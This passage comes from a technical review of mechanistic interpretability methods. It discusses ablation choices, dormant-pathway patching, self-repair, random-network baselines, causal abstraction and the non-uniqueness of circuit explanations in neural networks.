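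The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions at all. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed more about what kind of causal claim an abstract makes, with a kappa of 0.56. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation score to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions.

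A paper can test an assumption without listing it, as Wang and colleagues do with their completeness criterion, which tests whether the circuit includes every route to the answer. Lin and Liu want authors to name each assumption, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were false. Doing so here might have drawn attention to another assumption, that patching does not open dormant routes. Lin and Liu say Wang and colleagues never engaged with it.

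### How much of a group matters, and why

Yavuz ran two studies to see what a demonstration like Goodfire's can fail to reveal. One used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, and ten questions about capital cities with two options each, such as Paris and Stockholm. Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons based on how much zeroing them seemed to hurt the right answer, and measured the answer margin (the right option's logit minus the wrong option's). Zeroing the 12 neurons cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons also cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

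When Yavuz gave the neurons the values they take on other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. Their activations are nearly the same whatever the question, typically differing from their average by 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing the neurons removes a constant that the model relies on, so it can hurt the model's recall of capitals without revealing how the model recalls them.

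Comparing the selected neurons with random ones cannot isolate the effect of the information they carry, because the two groups also differ in how much the model depends on them. A better control replaces the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions. However, the neurons may carry something that all these questions share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. The replacement would leave that information unchanged, so this control would not reveal its effect.

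The other study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer "Scar", a model must first identify Simba, the intermediate answer that Yavuz calls the bridge. From 20 questions, Yavuz kept those that a model answered correctly by a sufficient margin and whose separate steps it also answered correctly. This left 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" In 28 of the 32 cases, the model then ranked the bridge above the right answer. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

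Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test every one. The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that flipped the answer contained between one and eight neurons. For the *Lion King* question, it contained four in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 cases (3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma), two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer.

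Disjoint subsets were much more common when the model's confidence was low. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the original margin was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Part of this difference is expected, because a smaller change is enough to overturn a small margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the Qwen results and calls the pattern exploratory.

These are small studies of models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz mostly chose neurons that are strong individually, so the method could miss neurons that matter only in combination. The interventions affected only the last token of the prompt, and each question had a single random control group. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from logits and did not check that the model writes the bridge when each one is patched. Where the 12 neurons contain no disjoint subsets, there may still be alternatives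 elsewhere in the network, like the rival circuits Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so these results don't show whether a smaller or different group would have turned "Scar" into "Simba" there.

### What does an ablation remove?

The neurons in the capitals study looked important or irrelevant depending on the replacement value. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, had already found the same problem in scores for whole circuits. Zero ablation deletes everything a component outputs, including any part that never changes. Mean ablation and resample ablation (which uses the component's value from another input) delete only what varies across the chosen inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also points out that there is no reason to think of zero as neutral, since a component's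 output may never normally be close to it.

Miller and colleagues rescored the indirect object identification circuit with small changes to the method, such as cutting connections between heads instead of replacing the heads' whole outputs, or resampling activations instead of averaging them. The original score was 87%. Some combinations of changes gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning that it favours the wrong name. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which cuts particular connections at particular tokens, had a median well over 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a much higher score than averaging the logit differences first.

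The choice of replacement value can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a network compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far in a string that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every string. Zeroing the connection destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the connection is resampled instead, it receives an identical copy of the information from another string, so it can be left out. In an earlier study, three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they searched by resampling, while the study had defined the true circuit by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

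Two ablation methods can give the same circuit different scores without either score being wrong, because the methods can test different claims. In GPT-2 small, according to Miller and colleagues, zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes the components that determine that a name should come next. Mean ablation tests only how the model chooses between names, given that a name comes next. Researchers make a mistake when they pick a replacement value for convenience and then make a claim that requires a different one.

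Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different kinds of ablation on one scale. They pair each prompt with a counterpart that has the opposite answer, such as a true and a false version of a statement. The dose of a replacement value v is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of the component's two activations and Δ is its activation on the counterpart minus its activation on the original prompt. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. On the true statement, leaving the neuron at 5 is a dose of +1, setting it to 4 removes the signal (a dose of 0), and setting it to 3 reverses the signal (a dose of −1). Setting it to zero is a dose of −4, which is four times as strong as a full reversal. On the false statement, the same zero is a dose of +4 and exaggerates the signal it was meant to delete.

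Some later studies repeat their tests with several kinds of ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures the effects of fixed sets of heads under removal and under patching in two directions. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits seemed to do slightly better on the kind of input used to find them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation, but it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant in any model under mean ablation. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations rather than to real specialisation. The comparison is imperfect because, in the larger models, mean ablation reduced the accuracy of the circuits' shared core to almost nothing.

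### Patches that open a new route

An intervention can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patches that change activations along a single direction. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. The network's three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes x to the output.

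On an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). On an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5). Suppose the second run is patched into the first along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The patch gives these units the sum they have in the second run, which is 5, and keeps their difference at 1. They become 3 and 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, but only because the patch has activated the second unit, which is zero for every real input.

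Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, where they looked for the signal to the name movers that encodes whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired output, and found a direction inside an MLP layer that, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little to the task. Patching along this direction cut the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%, yet patching the entire layer, which includes the direction, increased the difference by 8%. When they patched along only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the cut fell to 13.5%. For a direction in the residual stream, the same check reduced the cut only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A cut of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

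In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion". They regard such findings as discoveries about how networks spread information across units. They also argue that the check would reject the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees does the copying. They calculate that patching along only the part of that unit's direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5.

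That figure depends on Wu and colleagues leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Stretching it back to unit length, as ordinary patching along a direction requires, gives an output of 5 again. But the illusory direction then passes the check too, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output, and what remains of both directions lies along it. So the check cannot single out the illusion in the toy network, with or without stretching. In GPT-2 small, as many as 768 independent directions in the MLP layer can affect its output, so what remains of two directions can differ, and the check may be able to tell them apart.

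Wu and colleagues also object that patching along the MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that an effect of this size still matters, since several components usually contribute to the same task and three with effects this strong would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second example, on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction trained that way may only make the model return the other prompt's answer, so this example is weaker evidence.

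The hardest result to dismiss is that patching the whole layer has no useful effect. The MLP direction therefore works only when the patch separates it from activity that normally cancels it. Changing this direction can influence the answer, but it would be a mistake to claim that the model uses it to track the names.

Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, generalised the problem by defining a hidden pathway as any unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour under an intervention. To find out how often interventions use such pathways, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted some in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways are inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off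 shows which successes depended on them. Across 1,405,500 interventions, trained searches were especially prone to relying on these pathways. When the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes on a pronoun task relied mainly on them.

On the pronoun task, checking whether the patched activations looked unusual was worse than guessing at identifying the false successes. Liu and Chen got better results from a test that holds later neurons within the range of values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside that range, but was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within it.

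In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where Liu and Chen deliberately barred a search from using the genuine signal. About 30% of that search's successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons. Hidden pathways therefore seem to be a serious risk for trained searches but a small one for ordinary patching, at least as far as this test can detect them.

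### Networks that compensate

Interventions can also change what the rest of the network contributes, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this is common on ordinary text across model sizes and families. They replaced the output of one head at a time and compared the change in the model's output with the head's direct contribution to it. For many heads in later layers, the change was smaller than the contribution because the rest of the network partly compensated.

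It is natural to imagine that backups switch on when something breaks. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they were active all along as counterweights. In their account, a later component's contribution to the answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is the dose applied to an earlier component, "own" is what the later component contributes regardless of that signal, and γ is its fixed response to the signal. Suppose that own is 1 and γ is −3. In a normal run, with λ = 1, the component contributes −2 and so works against the correct answer. When an ablation removes the signal, λ is 0 and the contribution becomes +1. This looks like a rescue, but the component's response to the signal has not changed.

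Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four language models. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Of 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects of two new doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

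This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair needs no special repair mechanism, but weaker evidence that all of it has this one explanation. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, and some components did not fit. The straight line also holds only for doses between −1 and +1, and zero ablation can fall well outside that range.

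Researchers can find backups directly by removing the main components first and then ablating the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads in GPT-2 small this way. Across four kinds of replacement value, this method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head 94–97% of the time, compared with 60–75% for ablating heads one at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on mice. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain region that prepares movements, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing one side alone would not have revealed that each side can restore the other.

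### Causal relevance and causal role

Hu and colleagues use the zebra finch to distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain disrupts its song immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird soon sings normally again. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that depend on input from the region, so the disruption doesn't show that the region produces the song.

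Finding a component's role requires an intervention for which rival accounts predict different results. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation, then using it to predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change and in what direction, and which should stay roughly the same.

One explanation of Yavuz's results on two-step questions is that the patched neurons carry the bridge, so the patch inserts "Simba". Another is that the patch damages the route to "Scar" and leaves "Simba" as the next best answer. Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, and damage alone would not obviously produce such a large rise. But giving the neurons their activations from an unrelated two-step question also cut the margin by 85–92%, which points to damage, and Yavuz accepts that disruption explains part of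 the effect. A better test would patch in the activations for a different bridge, such as France, while the model answers the *Lion King* question. The logit for "France" should rise if the neurons carry the bridge, but there is no reason it should if the patch only damages the route to "Scar".

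## Do the usual tests rule out chance and rival explanations?

Patching in the activations for "France" would distinguish between two particular explanations of Yavuz's neurons. Two more general doubts apply to nearly every result in interpretability. The same method might have produced an equally good result on a network that had learned nothing, and a different explanation of the trained network might pass the same tests. Researchers can check whether a result is due to chance by running their method on random networks. Rival explanations are harder to rule out, because they can remain consistent with the data no matter how much researchers collect.

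### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some were likely to look significant by chance.

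In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a worse version of this problem. The neuroscientists could fix theirs by correcting for the number of tests, but that often isn't enough in interpretability, because many different explanations fit the same recorded activations.

Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language model. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several principal components (the directions along which these averages vary most) correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of sentences outside its training set better than chance.

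These two findings probably have different causes. Testing many components at a threshold of one in 20 will produce some false positives, as it did with the salmon. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as luck because its accuracy held up on new sentences. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it, and negative reviews contain more words like "terrible". The random network therefore does contain information about the sentences, unlike the salmon's brain, which contained none about the photographs. It would still be a mistake to conclude from the probe's accuracy that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

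### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with several random versions. One had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output.

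To score a feature, a language model wrote an explanation of it using texts on which it was active. The language model then used that explanation to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of passages. Features from the trained and random versions of the largest Pythia model got similar scores. Scores were near chance only for a version of the trained model in which every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so no token had a consistent representation.

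Examples of the features suggest why. In an untrained model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches, training devices or running shoes. Random layers can preserve enough information about the current token for an SAE to find a direction for it. The explanation "active on this word" is then accurate and easily gets a high score, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the model learned about trainers.

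Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, and some features were active on many tokens and still matched their explanations well. Features in random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So the SAEs may well have found learned concepts in the trained models, as Heap and colleagues stress, but an average interpretability score doesn't show this. The scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small, so a control that worked on a small model may not work on a large one.

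Korznikov and colleagues randomized part of the SAE rather than the language model. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder holds the feature's direction. The researchers froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the directions move only a limited distance from where they started. On the trained model Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

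| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Such scores can't certify that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the baseline with limited movement is less random than it sounds. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with some other direction that training favours. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The baseline SAE could therefore learn a great deal within this limit, so its good scores don't show that learning was unnecessary.

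### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

One might hope that interventions would do better, because they test what activations do as well as what they contain. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories unconnected to the model's workings. The usual measure of such a match is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable v in the algorithm and the activations h that supposedly represent it,

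IIA = (1/|X|²) Σ 1[A(b; v ← v(s)) = N(b; h ← h(s))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of inputs b and s in the set X. A is the algorithm's output on b after v has taken the value it has on s, and N is the network's output on b after the matching patch. The bracket counts 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. With large input sets, researchers estimate the average from a sample of pairs.

Suppose the algorithm for indirect object identification has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the repeated name came second, so the algorithm outputs "Mary". If the variable instead takes its value from a sentence that repeats the first name, the algorithm outputs "John". The network passes the test on this pair of sentences if patching in the matching activations from the other sentence makes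 it output "John" too.

A variable may not correspond to a set of individual neurons, so researchers use an alignment map φ to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, then convert the result back with φ's inverse. Distributed alignment search, for instance, uses a rotation, which is linear. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves that task.

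The theorem allows φ to be any reversible function on each layer, however complicated, and needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

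If the activations in a layer identify the input, φ can act as a lookup table that translates them into the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. After an exchange, the inverse of φ can send the new combination of values to activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The match then comes from the map and is not evidence of how the network computes. Sutter and colleagues describe this as extreme overfitting.

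The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't apply to random networks. Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally, using a reversible neural network as φ and training it to make the outputs agree. On indirect object identification, they reached an IIA of 100% on held-out examples for randomly initialised Pythia models of every size they tried, from 31 to 410 million parameters, even though these models could not do the task at all. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from data. On another task, the IIA for one algorithm stayed around 50% with every kind of map, probably because the maps they trained were not powerful enough.

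Linear maps, by contrast, came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter model only after the model had learned the task in training. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, but relying on them creates the dilemma in the paper's title. There is evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, and a linear map could miss it. A map flexible enough to find that information may also match the network to an algorithm the network doesn't implement.

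### Testing against random weights

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that any interpretability method can use.

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Create B networks with the same architecture but random weights.
3. Run the whole method on each random network, including any search or training, and score the resulting explanation.
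4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and calculate p = (1 + count)/(B + 1).

Adding 1 to both numbers keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen threshold. The third step repeats the search for each random network because searching can produce a good score by itself. Scoring the trained network's explanation on random networks instead would give only the trained network this advantage and make it look special.

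Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks each, and it ruled out many apparent discoveries but not all. For sentiment, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. For the locations of places, they randomised a Pythia model's layers but kept its trained embeddings, and the final layers passed.

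With only 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer passes at the 5% threshold only if it beats all 20. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random networks. The sentiment result is therefore weak evidence that training added nothing, especially since the trained network's advantage grew in later layers.

The choice of what to randomise also determines what a pass can rule out.

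| Control | A score that beats it does not come merely from |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Chance associations between activations and labels |
| Random weights throughout | The input passing through the architecture |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the embeddings already contain |
| Trained network, partly random SAE | A dictionary built around random directions or activation patterns |

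Méloux and colleagues call the strictest of these controls "a very low bar". If an explanation scores higher on the trained network than on random ones, training contributed to the score, but a wrong explanation can easily benefit from training too. Swapping the labels "name mover" and "S-inhibition" leaves a circuit's faithfulness unchanged, so the mislabelled version outscores random networks by exactly as much as the original. A random network can't stand in for this rival, which is another explanation of the same trained network.

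### What it takes to identify an explanation

Statisticians call a model identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the data. In symbols, θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′, where P_θ is the distribution when the parameter is θ. A scale that shows only the combined weight of two parcels can't identify the weight of either one. Repeated readings reduce the random error in the total, but they don't show how much of it belongs to each parcel.

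To apply the idea to neural networks, Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by three choices. E is the set of explanations under consideration, such as all circuits. μ is a distribution over questions about the network, such as what it would output after a particular ablation. D measures how far an explanation's answer is from the true one. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = E_q∼μ[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

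where E_q∼μ means the average over questions q drawn from μ. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the smallest error, apart from differences that the researchers have agreed to ignore. Adding questions to μ can make a task identifiable, and adding candidates to E can make it unidentifiable. Collecting more answers to the same questions does neither.

The usual tests are likely to leave rival explanations open, because many explanations can fit the same observations and many parts of a network can each be sufficient for the same behaviour. For example, Yavuz found disjoint groups of neurons that could each flip an answer.

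### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Nobody can check every candidate in a large network, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first ran every possible subnetwork alone, with all other neurons and connections removed, and found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error. They then tried to read every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. A reading counted as valid if the neuron's activations were always consistent with the gate's output. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid readings, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

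They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms had mappings with a perfect IIA of 1, and 159 of these mappings were minimal. All of these explanations fully meet the field's own criteria.

The counts vary a lot between networks. Across networks of the same size trained on XOR or simpler gates, Méloux and colleagues found an average of about 10 perfect minimal mappings and 107,000 circuit readings per network. The network with 159 mappings therefore has unusually many, but non-uniqueness is common. When they varied the hidden layers' width, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

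| Change to the network | Effect on the number of explanations |
|---|---|
| Hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons | The median rises from 38 to 910,000 circuit readings, and from 8 to 3,700 mappings |
| Trained on more gates at once, from 1 to 4 | Both counts fall |
| Trained on more gates at once, from 4 to 6 | No significant further change |
| Noise added to the inputs during training | Fewer circuits, but more readings in total |

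Large models are much wider than these networks, which suggests that they have far more explanations, but they also do many more things at once, which might reduce the number of explanations for each. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues also trained a somewhat larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They made its last layers only three neurons wide so that they could search them, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits. The problem therefore persists with realistic inputs, though the part they searched was still tiny.

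### How different are the rivals?

Such large counts make the disagreement look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit in another XOR network. In two of them, the output neuron receives P ("the inputs are equal") and Q ("the inputs are not both 1"). The neuron computes "not P" in one reading and "not P, and Q" in the other. These two formulas give the same output for every pair of inputs, because unequal inputs can't both be 1.

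These readings disagree only when P and Q are both false. No real input can produce that case, because its two values would have to differ and both be 1. Checking activations on real inputs therefore can't separate the readings, but patching can. On the input (1, 1), P is true and Q is false. Replacing the activation for P with its value from (0, 1) makes both false. "Not P" then predicts an output of 1, and "not P, and Q" predicts 0, so the test rules out at least one of them.

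The algorithm-first search, which does use patches, was much more selective in that network. Only 4 of 56 candidate algorithms had a perfect mapping. All four amount to "at least one input is 1, and not both". Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in that each gate in one is the negation of the matching gate in the other. The other two add an unnecessary second check that at least one input is 1. None uses the other obvious method, which is to look for "the first but not the second" or "the second but not the first".

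The tests still don't show where the network computes "at least one input is 1", because either of two neurons can play that part. But the number of explanations matters less than whether they disagree about anything important. Someone who reported only the idea common to all four algorithms would have learned something true about this network, as far as these tests can show.

### Do language models have rival circuits?

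*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looks at this question in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a target token from earlier in the prompt. Each prompt contained five tokens, the target, ten unrelated tokens and then the original five again, and the model had to predict what came next. The researchers drew the tokens from four bands according to how common they were in the training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They ran three searches for each model and set of tokens, which produced 75 circuits.

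The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output. If two connections can each do the same job, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. Slight differences in the prompts or in the order in which it tests connections could therefore lead ACDC to find different circuits in the same model.

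The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this does not show that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. Activations from one band worked when patched into runs on another. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits that did the same thing.

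Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have found one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memorised pairs. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the models used different groups of components for the two rules. The same search and comparison found that the circuits differed in both their structure and what they did. This makes it much less likely that the method overlooked a large difference between rare and common tokens. It could still have missed an accuracy advantage smaller than 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, or a difference confined to particular token positions or features inside a component.

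Scoring methods can also hide differences between circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. In these experiments, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so circuits that would perform very differently with only their selected connections can all look excellent.

So language models do have many circuits for one behaviour, though there is no sign that these particular circuits are rival mechanisms. The circuits are interchangeable, but that doesn't show that they share a known algorithm. The experiments suggest that the models copy rare and common tokens in the same way, but don't establish what each shared connection does.

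### Dictionaries of different sizes

The parts that researchers use to describe a network may not be unique either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique and complete and its features can't be divided further. They compared SAEs that were trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small but had dictionaries of different sizes, from 768 to 98,304 features.

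Their method, called stitching, inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the feature adds information the smaller dictionary lacked. If reconstruction gets worse, the feature mostly duplicates information already there, and should replace the smaller dictionary's version instead of being added alongside it. The larger SAEs had features of both kinds. The smaller dictionaries were therefore missing some information, not just representing the same information differently.

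Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two active features to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. SAE training rewards having few active features, so a large enough SAE will tend to learn a "blue square" feature even if the network represents blue and square separately.

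To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained further SAEs on the feature directions of existing ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts also resembled features in smaller SAEs. This suggests that features are combinations, but SAEs are built to find sparse combinations, so the test partly relies on the method it is testing. The resemblance to features in smaller SAEs doesn't remove this concern, because it also depends on SAEs. The stitching result is stronger because it depends on whether adding a feature improves reconstruction.

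Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs probably won't produce canonical features. They don't know whether canonical features exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Accept several explanations, add criteria, or ask for less

If several explanations pass the tests, one option is to accept them all as equivalent. Physicists do something like this with Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which Méloux and colleagues describe as having different entities but identical predictions. The six-feature and nine-feature dictionaries are similar, since anyone can translate "blue square" into "blue" plus "square" and back.

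But whether explanations are equivalent depends on the questions researchers want to answer. "Not P" and "not P, and Q" are equivalent for someone who cares only about real inputs, but not for someone who plans to intervene on the network. Researchers therefore have to show that the alternatives are interchangeable for their purpose, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does by moving circuits and activations between bands. They should also limit their claims to what the alternatives share. That paper suggests repeating a search and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. This is a sensible way to find stable structure, but it can discard genuine backups, because when either of two connections is enough, each may appear in only about half the runs.

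Another option is to add criteria until fewer explanations pass. For example, a patch could rule out at least one of the two readings of the XOR circuit, and allowing only linear maps excluded the perfect match with an untrained Pythia model. Méloux and colleagues also suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. Preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good enough reason to reject a completely different account.

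An extra criterion helps only if we have some reason to expect the true explanation to meet it. An arbitrary rule, such as choosing the first circuit in alphabetical order, can always produce a unique answer. The patch on P and Q is a better criterion because the readings imply different results for it. Linearity falls between these two. It has some empirical support, but a network that uses the algorithm would still fail if it represented a variable non-linearly.

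The pragmatic reply is that an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control the network. Different explanations can be good for different purposes, so nobody needs the one true explanation. Méloux and colleagues take this position in *The Dead Salmons*. They don't think it makes explanations subjective, because the network determines which explanations do best once researchers have chosen the questions, the candidate explanations and the measure of error. Wu and colleagues relied on a similar argument when they defended distributed alignment search against the charge that it activates dormant pathways.

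However, control alone is too easy to achieve. In their tests, Sutter and colleagues' maps gave perfect control over an untrained model's answers. This may satisfy someone who only wants to change the outputs, but the maps had learned how to produce those outputs, and they don't show what the model does without intervention. A pragmatist can exclude such cases by requiring the explanation to predict the unaltered model's behavior as well.

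Prediction is a more demanding goal, especially on untested inputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can differ arbitrarily on new data. If a safety team has two such explanations of why a model refuses harmful requests, and they predict different responses to a new kind of jailbreak, the team can't use both to decide whether the model is safe to release. It needs a test that separates them or another reason to trust one more.

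## Can a language model check explanations of a network?

Testing explanations by hand is slow, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have millions of features, so researchers increasingly use language models both to write explanations and to check them. The checks' usefulness depends largely on whether they test the explanations against the network itself or only compare one text with another.

### Labels that predict activations

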